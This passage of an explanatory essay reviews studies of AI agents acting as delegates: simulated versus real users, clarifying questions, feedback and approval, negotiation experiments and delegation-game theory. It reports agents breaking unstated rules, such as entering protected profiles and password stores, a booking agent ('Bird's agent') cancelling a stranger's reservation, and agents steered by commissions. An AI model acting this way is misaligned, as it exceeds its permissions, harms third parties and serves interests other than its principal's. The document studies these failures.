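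That warning applies to most tests of this kind because hiring people to answer thousands of questions is slow and expensive. Three 2026 studies measured how much difference it makes.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. An agent running on GPT-5.2 dealt with these people and with 31 simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

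The simulated customers were wordier and politer than real ones, and tended to supply their details unprompted. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A typical simulated customer opened with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. An agent given all these details never has to work out that it should ask for an order number, so the test doesn't measure the skill that matters here.

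More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues also described real customers' habits to GPT-5-mini in a prompt, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can both overstate and understate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of trial runs with simulated users, it succeeded with 39% of American participants. On tasks where it had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded with 31%.

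The second gap may be partly an artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues picked those tasks after only five trial runs each. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have failed every trial by chance. The differences between groups of people don't have this problem. The agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users predicted the second group's results less well.

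*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the answers themselves. Its agents planned deliveries, staff rotas and similar operations for an operator who knew facts missing from the records, such as that one driver had to be back by 10:00. The operator was either one of 19 people, over 79 sessions, or a language model. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the language model's.

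The effect on the plans was less clear. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% of those with the simulated operator, so people were not simply harder to work with. After revisions, six of the 79 plans made with people were unworkable, compared with four of the 66 made with the simulated operator, a difference too small to mean much. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a simulated operator that replies more like a person.

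Incomplete answers can greatly reduce what a question is worth. Suppose travellers with a deadline fail to mention it 43% of the time when the agent asks, and those without one never mention one. If the agent hears nothing about a deadline, the chance of one is still 16%, and the late flight is the better choice. Over all cases, the extra cost averages $98, compared with $36 if answers were complete, so the question is worth $22 instead of $84. The question is still worth asking, but a test with a user who always answers completely would overstate its value almost fourfold.

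### Do agents ask about what matters?

Tang and colleagues also computed the value of each missing fact. Because their tasks are mathematical planning problems, a program can find the best plan with and without a given fact. They define a fact's value as the largest loss possible under the safest plan when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. This is a worst-case measure, so it doesn't require probabilities, unlike the calculation by Dong and colleagues.

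Most of the useful facts have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. In a task about shared rides, the best plan changes on learning that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, but not on learning that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. A fact can also make the result worse without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe.

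Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so they were only slightly more likely to uncover a fact that mattered than a twin. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of the 43 tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. The models could do the planning but failed to uncover the facts they needed.

Some facts matter only in combination. In the ride-sharing task, a 25-minute limit on journeys has no effect by itself but becomes important once the agent knows the other facts. An agent that estimates the value of one question at a time, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, would assign no value to asking about the limit until it had learned those facts.

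In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of missing information across 48 computer tasks and 20,160 runs. The models included GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, each running in four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. Each task had a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. With full instructions, agents finished the task without breaking its rules 76.5% of the time.

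Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the benefit of the agents' questions without answering any. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result on the full version. This avoids the problem of simulated users but assumes that a single question would have restored all the missing information. The last column, calculated from their figures, uses the result on the incomplete version as the floor.

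| What was wrong with the instructions | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers | Share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 0.13 |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 0.38 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 0.17 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.07 |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.04 |

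Even with generous answers, the agents' questions would have recovered little, mainly because the agents asked so few. They did best when the goal was missing, a gap that is hard to overlook. When a constraint was missing, they finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and broke a rule every time. The instructions for Bird's gym agent were also missing a constraint.

The score of zero is harsh because nobody had told the agents the rules. But the rules included staying out of protected profiles and password stores, and a cautious employee might well check before opening those.

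How often an agent asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in about 27% of runs in one harness and in 9–11% in the other three. A model's rate of asking in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in others.

People's corrections to their own questions show what they tend to leave out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers reworded a question after seeing an AI research agent's answer. The new wording added information in 176 of them. Most often it narrowed the scope, for example to a period or a population (45% of cases). It also supplied a technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

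Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions. Leaving out the scope or the technical terms clearly lowered the quality of the reports that three research agents wrote, including one running on GPT-5.4. Leaving out preferences mattered less. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing the missing details, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations remained as accurate as before, so a reader could get a well-sourced report on the wrong question without any warning.

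### Questions, corrections and permission

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) distinguishes asking before acting from two other ways a delegate can involve the principal: feedback, in which the person corrects a draft, and control, in which the person approves or blocks an action. The benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service (retail, telecoms and airlines), coding, research and bargaining. Agents do the tasks alone or with a user played by GPT-4.1, who either works as an equal partner or takes the lead.

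Averaged over five models, an equal partner raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13% to 67% on research tasks and from 39% to 52% on coding. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing overall, because a weak delegate can't do much with a good answer.

Wu and colleagues also report a "rescue rate", the fraction of failed tasks that succeed once a person takes part. This rate leaves out tasks that the agent solves alone but fails with a person. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved five alone and three with a partner. Its rescue rate was 7.7%, or two of the 26 tasks it had failed alone, so with a partner it failed four of the five tasks it had solved alone. The numbers are small, but they show why a study should report losses alongside rescues.

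When the simulated user took the lead and volunteered information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1's success rate rose further, to 64% on coding and 70% on research. Of the tasks that had failed with an equal partner, 27 now succeeded, while 13 that had succeeded now failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to information that came too early or was redundant or distracting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, another 2026 study, examines timing directly by injecting answers at set points in a long task.

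The next table shows which form of involvement helped GPT-4.1 with which problem. Each figure is the percentage of previously failed tasks that succeeded, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without permission.

| Problem | Questions only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has facts the agent lacks | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
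| A requirement is hidden | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people have requirements | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The goal changes along the way | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| An action needs permission | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |

Questions were the best single form of communication when facts were missing or the user had a hidden requirement. Feedback was better for problems that only showed up in a draft. Neither could replace a rule that certain actions need approval. Such a rule would also have worked for Bird's agent, whether or not it came up with a question to ask. Some of these differences are small, and the row on changing goals is based on at most 18 tasks.

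Even with simulated users, the user's personality could greatly affect how often the agent succeeded. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated user three personalities in each area, keeping its facts and permissions the same. GPT-4.1's success rate varied by less than 7 points between personalities in customer service, but by 22 points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining. Testing with only one cooperative user would have missed this variation.

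### Training agents to communicate in fewer words

The value of a question also depends on the effort it takes to ask and answer, which a delegate can reduce by communicating better. Gong and colleagues identify excess wording and extra exchanges as two sources of avoidable effort in a conversation. Extra exchanges follow when an agent's message doesn't address a need the other person has stated. For example, if a friend has said they can't meet before six, a shorter way of proposing five o'clock saves a few words but leads to another exchange.

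Their training method, Teacher-Assisted Communication Training (TACT), works on both. A small model, the student, holds conversations with a copy of itself. For each message the student sends, a larger model writes two alternatives. One shortens the message without changing any facts or commitments. The other may change the plan, for example by accepting the partner's constraint or suggesting another arrangement.

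The simulated partner then replies once to the original message and once to each alternative. TACT scores each exchange by how much it raises the probability that the student model assigns to the text of the student's goal. To qualify, an alternative must have a positive score. A reworded message must also be shorter than the original, and a new plan must score higher than the original. TACT picks the qualifying alternative with the highest score per token. The larger model is given that alternative and grades the student's original message token by token. The student learns from these grades and, after training, works without the larger model.

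A reworded message can have a higher score per token than the original even if it helps less, as long as it is short enough. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a brief promise might score well after a friendly reply and still leave the agreement unclear.

The table shows the results on 450 settings from SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations in which each character has a private goal. A language model scored from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal.

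| Version of the agent | Goal score | Tokens used | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 300 | 13.1 |
| Told to be concise | 4.69 | 235 | 13.0 |
| Trained on shorter wording only | 5.33 | 250 | 14.6 |
| Trained on better plans only | 5.07 | 311 | 13.0 |
| TACT (both) | 5.61 | 281 | 14.2 |

Training on wording saved tokens but led to more turns, while training on plans used more tokens and left the number of turns about the same. Training on both produced the highest goal score. The versions differed in how much training they received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each kind of training.

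On AgentSense, a different set of social scenarios, TACT raised goal success from 48% to 54%, reduced tokens by 12%, and lowered the average number of messages from 14.3 to 12.5. A simpler training method without the two kinds of alternative was equally successful, but TACT used about 6% fewer tokens and messages. Telling the untrained agent to be concise reduced tokens by 31% but lowered its success to 45%.

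Both the partners and the judges in these tests were language models, and the savings depended on which model was the partner. On SOTOPIA, TACT used 9% fewer tokens than the simpler method when the partner was a Llama model, but 24% more when each agent talked to a copy of itself. Gong and colleagues didn't test TACT with people, who may need more explanation than a language model or lose patience sooner.

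## Separating poor explanation from poor ability and conflicting motives

The same low score can result from failure to convey the goal, lack of ability or a conflicting motive. To find the cause, an experimenter can repeat the bookings, changing only one part of the set-up each time.

### Changing one part at a time

Four parts of the flight protocol can be changed: the writer, the delegate, the information and the incentives. A professional travel agent can write the message from the traveller's preference card. A stronger AI agent can read the original message. The traveller can look at the flights on sale before writing. Although an AI agent earns no commission itself, the company behind it may, and may give the agent a standing instruction to favour a partner airline. Removing that instruction changes the incentives, much as a flat fee would for a human travel agent.

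The table gives invented scores for four booking services. Each score is the percentage of 100 trips that the agent booked as the traveller would have.

| Change | Service A | Service B | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A better writer | 85 | 53 | 55 | 51 |
| A stronger delegate | 56 | 86 | 54 | 32 |
| The traveller sees the flights first | 58 | 51 | 84 | 50 |
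| No commission | 50 | 49 | 51 | 88 |

Service A's customers had the information they needed but wrote it down badly. Service B's agent couldn't do the job. Service C's customers wrote well enough but had to guess which of their preferences would matter. Service D's agent was serving somebody else, and a stronger agent made the results worse because it was better at finding the tickets that pay commission. With 100 trips per score, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points, so the small changes in the table are not evidence of a real difference.

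A stronger delegate may also raise the score by guessing what the message left out. To check for this, the experimenter can give the weaker agent the full preference card. If the agent then books 85% of trips correctly, it was already able to do the job and lacked only the goal, but if it stays near 50%, the problem is its ability.

Changing one part at a time can also miss a fault that has two causes. Suppose a fifth service scores 50 at the start, 52 with a better writer and 53 with a stronger agent, but 85 with both. The large improvement required both a good message and an agent that could use it. Anyone who tried only single changes would conclude that neither the writing nor the agent mattered, so at least the most likely pair is worth testing together.

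### Many writers, one model

Ellis and Huang kept the agent the same but changed the writer, replacing people's own prompts with AI-written descriptions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra also varied the writer, on a larger scale and with people who all had the same goal. Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks" for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it, one for the buyer and one for the seller.

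Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. At a price of $19,500, the buyer would gain $2,500 and the seller $1,500. If the agents didn't agree, neither side gained anything. Each participant's bonus was their two agents' average gain divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents averaged $2,500 as buyer and $1,500 as seller earned $2. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their own.

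eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, gives the sample as 299 people who wrote prompts and 304 who bargained with each other directly. The agents all ran on the same model and met in a round-robin tournament, with up to 12 rounds of offers per negotiation.

Having each agent negotiate with many counterparties separates the writer's influence from luck. Suppose Ann's buyer agent gains $2,600, $2,200 and $2,400 against three sellers, and Ben's gains $1,600, $1,200 and $1,400 against the same three. Ann's agent is $1,000 ahead every time, so the difference almost certainly comes from what Ann and Ben wrote. If the gap kept changing size and direction, chance in the model's output would be a better explanation.

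*Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that who wrote the prompt accounted for 73% of the variation in outcomes. Measured characteristics of the writers, like demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for 17%. Numerical summaries of the prompts' text accounted for 63%, so most of the writers' influence was visible in the wording. But with about 300 writers, a summary made of hundreds of numbers can fit the outcomes partly by chance. A test on new writers would be stronger evidence.

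Although the AI agents shared a model, their bargaining outcomes varied slightly more than those between people. eLLMo reports that the variance was 16.5% higher, which corresponds to a standard deviation only about 8% higher, and Imas and colleagues describe the human spread as similar, if not smaller. The shape of the distribution changed more. About 35% of deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14% between agents, and some agents left the seller with almost nothing. Women did worse than men as sellers when people bargained in person, but women's agents did better than men's, even though the agents had no information about who had written their instructions.

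*Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI agent to serve one's own objective. It finds that this ability varies widely and that people's characteristics partly predict it. Measured characteristics leave 83% of the variation unexplained, but 27% of the variation had nothing to do with who wrote the prompts, so at most 56% can come from unmeasured differences between writers. eLLMo's different definition, which equates machine fluency with the full 83%, therefore can't be right.

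Even that 56% reflects more than how well people explain what they want. The goal fit in one line: "Pay as little as possible, and never more than $22,000." The playbooks mostly added advice on how to haggle. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) also found that prompts can carry bargaining skill. In more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts competitors had designed and refined, principles from human negotiation theory still mattered. Some participants in the car experiment may also have practised more than others, so differences in effort count towards fluency too.

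Two additions would make the car experiment more informative about communication. The first is a baseline agent given only the one-line instruction, which would show how many playbooks helped at all. The second is to have the same people both bargain in person and write prompts. If good bargainers also wrote the best prompts, much of what looks like machine fluency would be ordinary bargaining skill.

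### One set of instructions, different models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) kept people's instructions fixed and changed the model. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings in four parallel markets, with no further human involvement. In two of the markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

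People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's and Opus's deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A principal's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether the delegate did well, at least when the principal can't see what a better delegate would have achieved.

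Instructions to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the chance of a sale or, after allowing for sellers' higher asking prices, the price. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas and colleagues' finding that prompts mattered a great deal and better models made little difference.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and used their answers to shape their agents' instructions, which probably made writing skill matter less. "Aggressive" is also a crude description of an instruction, and people chose that style themselves instead of being randomly assigned it. Haiku's users did worse because some of their counterparties had Opus. If everyone in the car experiment had switched to a better model, buyers and sellers would still have had the same $4,000 to divide.

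Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, made a broader comparison of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba across 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. All models received the same prompts, which set out the payoffs and told each agent to reject any contract that would lose it money.

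When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit, the middle ones 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. At least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the best. These losses clearly reflect poor ability or poor compliance, because the message contained the rule against accepting them. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

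How the two sides divided the profit depended more on which company made the model, as the table shows for the three best models. The last two columns average each model's results against the other two models. The figure for Qwen3-Max as a buyer follows from Liang and Xu's results for the separate pairings.

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Own share as buyer against the others | Own share as seller against the others |
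|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max is a weak seller, so it looks like a strong buyer in the first column, where it buys from a copy of itself. An experimenter who tests a delegate against only one counterparty can easily mistake the counterparty's errors for the delegate's skill.

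In Liang and Xu's study, four experimental factors together explain only 7% of the variation in efficiency and 15% of the variation in how the agents split the profit. The headline percentages are shares of that explained variation. Capability accounts for 66% of it for efficiency, and the agents' prompted patience accounts for 90% of it for the split. The four factors did not include which company made the model.

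The patience result also raises a problem for scoring messages by how faithfully they describe the principal's goal, because in bargaining the most accurate description isn't always the most useful instruction. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal keeps with every extra round, so a setting of 0.9 means it keeps 90%. Suppose that 0.9 also reflects the principal's true cost of delay. Five of the nine models still earned more as buyers with a setting that overstated that cost, and GPT-4o-mini earned 278 payoff units more at 0.7 than at 0.9. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gains are probably smaller in new negotiations.

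### Who makes the final decision

A good delegate can also do badly because its principal overrules it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout and varied who made the final decision. In the study, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. The game assigned the chip values, so players had no personal tastes to explain to the AI.

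Each game offered one kind of help, which players could use or ignore on every turn. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had planned. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't stop it. The table compares each kind of help with an earlier experiment in which people played without AI and achieved 0.537 of the maximum gain.

| Kind of help | Change in the group's gain | Players who would choose it again |
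|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. The delegate's gain is suggestive at best, because it is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10).

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often reducing the size of the trade than increasing it. Only 31% changed their offer after hearing from the coach. When players did hand over to the delegate, its offers reached the other players unchanged.

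However, the accepted offers that players made with AI help created almost the same joint value per trade in the adviser and delegate games (3.20 and 3.29). Offers that people made without help differed more, creating 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Editing the adviser's suggestions can't have directly caused that gap. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' good offers improved the rest of the game, but also acknowledge that better players may have chosen to play unaided when the alternative was full delegation.

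Groups in delegate games reached about 0.62 of the maximum, although players used the delegate for only about half of their offers. Simulated groups with AI agents in all three seats reached 0.595. The difference is within the margin of error, but the games without humans should have scored highest if human interference were the only problem.

Time pressure may also have affected the results. The model took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider suggestions from the adviser or coach but did not disadvantage them when the delegate moved for them. Zhu and colleagues recommend requiring some players, chosen at random, to delegate, so that the results don't depend on who chooses to use the AI. A longer turn would remove the time pressure.

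### Alignment and capability in delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines these causes mathematically. In a *delegation game*, several principals each have an agent, and the agents interact on their behalf. The principals can do badly because of a control problem, where an agent fails to act as its own principal would like, or a cooperation problem, where the agents work badly together.

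The paper divides each problem into alignment and capability. *Alignment* is how similar two parties' preferences are once both are on a common scale. *Capability* is how well a party satisfies its own preferences. The two measures are independent, so an agent that always satisfies its own preferences is fully capable even if its principal hates the result.

Suppose three flights are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to the traveller. An agent with no skill picks at random, which is worth 0.53 on average. The table shows what happens as skill rises for two agents, one that shares the traveller's preferences and one that wants the worst flight because that flight pays a commission. Half skill means the agent finds its favourite flight half the time and otherwise picks at random.

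| Agent's favourite | No skill | Half skill | Full skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's best flight | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1 |
| The traveller's worst flight | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

Perfect alignment without skill is worth no more than a random choice, and skill without alignment is worse than that. Together, the two measures do limit how badly a single principal can do. Suppose the agent's valuation of each option differs from the principal's by at most *m*, and the agent picks an option within *r* of the best by its own valuation. The principal then loses at most

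*r* + 2*m*.

The *m* counts twice because the agent may overvalue the option it picks and undervalue the one the principal would have picked. With *r* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.05, the principal loses at most 0.2.

The bound depends on the largest disagreement, not the average one. An agent could agree with the traveller about 999 flights out of 1,000 but greatly overvalue the other one, a cheap ticket with a terrible layover. Its preferences would look almost perfectly aligned on average, but a skilled agent would pick that ticket whenever it was available.

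When agents serve different principals, the outcome can be poor even if each agent is capable and aligned with its own principal. Suppose two gym members both use booking agents, and each agent can either wait its turn or cancel the other member's place. If both wait, each member gets a payoff of 3. If only one cancels, its member gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both cancel, each gets 1. A perfectly loyal and capable agent will cancel, because that is better for its own member whatever the other agent does, so both members end up with 1 instead of 3. Clearer instructions about what each member wants for themselves would not help, but a rule against cancelling other people's places would.

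### When to delegate despite misalignment

Principals can rarely wait for a perfect delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when an imperfect one is good enough. Its answer depends on the agent's *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are), its *values* (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its *reach* (which decisions and options it has access to). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

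A person can benefit from delegating to an agent with conflicting motives if the agent knows more than they do. Suppose one of two airlines will have a long delay today, which would cost the traveller $200, and the traveller has no idea which. Choosing alone, they lose $100 on average. A travel agent knows which airline will be late but also gets a $50 commission from one of them. If the agent cares as much about the traveller's money as its own, it always picks the punctual airline, because the $200 loss is larger than the commission. Delegating therefore saves the traveller $100 on average.

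The same agent is a bad choice when both flights are punctual and the one with the commission costs $30 more. The agent will book that flight, and the traveller could have saved the $30 by reading the prices. Even a $1 commission would cause this problem if the tickets differed by 50 cents. In general, an agent can be trusted with one kind of decision if its knowledge helps more than its bias hurts there, but trusting it with every possible decision includes those where its bias matters most.

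Herrmann and colleagues prove a strict version of this for agents whose values may differ from the principal's. The principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent would share every strict preference the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The proof assumes that both sides maximise expected value and that the range of possible decisions is wide. Language models may not behave so consistently, which Herrmann and colleagues expect to make the problem harder.

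When the principal and the agent want the same thing, universal delegation still requires a demanding condition that philosophers call *total trust*. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects at least a certain payoff from something, the principal must expect at least that much too.

In an example from the paper, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Bob is too cautious, putting the chance at 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. Alice can safely let Bob decide on any bet on rain whose price is set in advance. For example, she would refuse a bet that costs 55 cents and pays $1 if it rains, but Bob accepts it exactly when it will rain, for an average gain of 22.5 cents.

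Now suppose someone offers the bet at 90 cents, but only on days when Bob says 60%. Alice would make a guaranteed profit of 10 cents by accepting. Bob would refuse, because he estimates the bet is worth only 60 cents. Bob knows more than Alice about the weather and wants her to win, but she still does better by making this decision herself.

Herrmann and colleagues isolate reach by giving Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values but different boxes to open. Each gets one box at random from those within their reach. They can open it and take whatever is inside, including a loss, or leave it shut and get nothing. Each box's possible payoffs are equally likely.

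| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Decision | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$6, $3, $9 | $2.00 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −$8, −$4, $12 | $0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −$10, $2, $3 | −$1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | $1, $2, $3, $4 | $2.50 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | $5 | $5.00 | Open | Bob |

Alice averages $0.67 per box and Bob averages $1.90, although he is no wiser than she is, so Alice should delegate to Bob if he charges less than the $1.23 difference. His fee is a simple form of misalignment because she would prefer not to pay it.

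Herrmann and colleagues use a score that puts the advantage higher, at 1.46, and suggest that Alice would happily pay Bob any fee below that. This limit is slightly too high because the score also penalises each of them for prizes missed in boxes they leave shut, and Alice faces the box with missed prizes more often. At a fee of $1.40, she would keep $0.50 on average, less than the $0.67 she would make alone.

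An agent's reach can also make delegation worse. An ordinary gym member can't cancel a stranger's reservation, so someone booking by hand never has to decide whether to do it. Bird's agent found a way to, and so faced a decision that Bird's request didn't cover. Experimenters will miss such decisions if they test agents only on tasks as people normally encounter them. They also need to test situations that only the agent could get into, such as a booking system that lets it change other customers' tickets.
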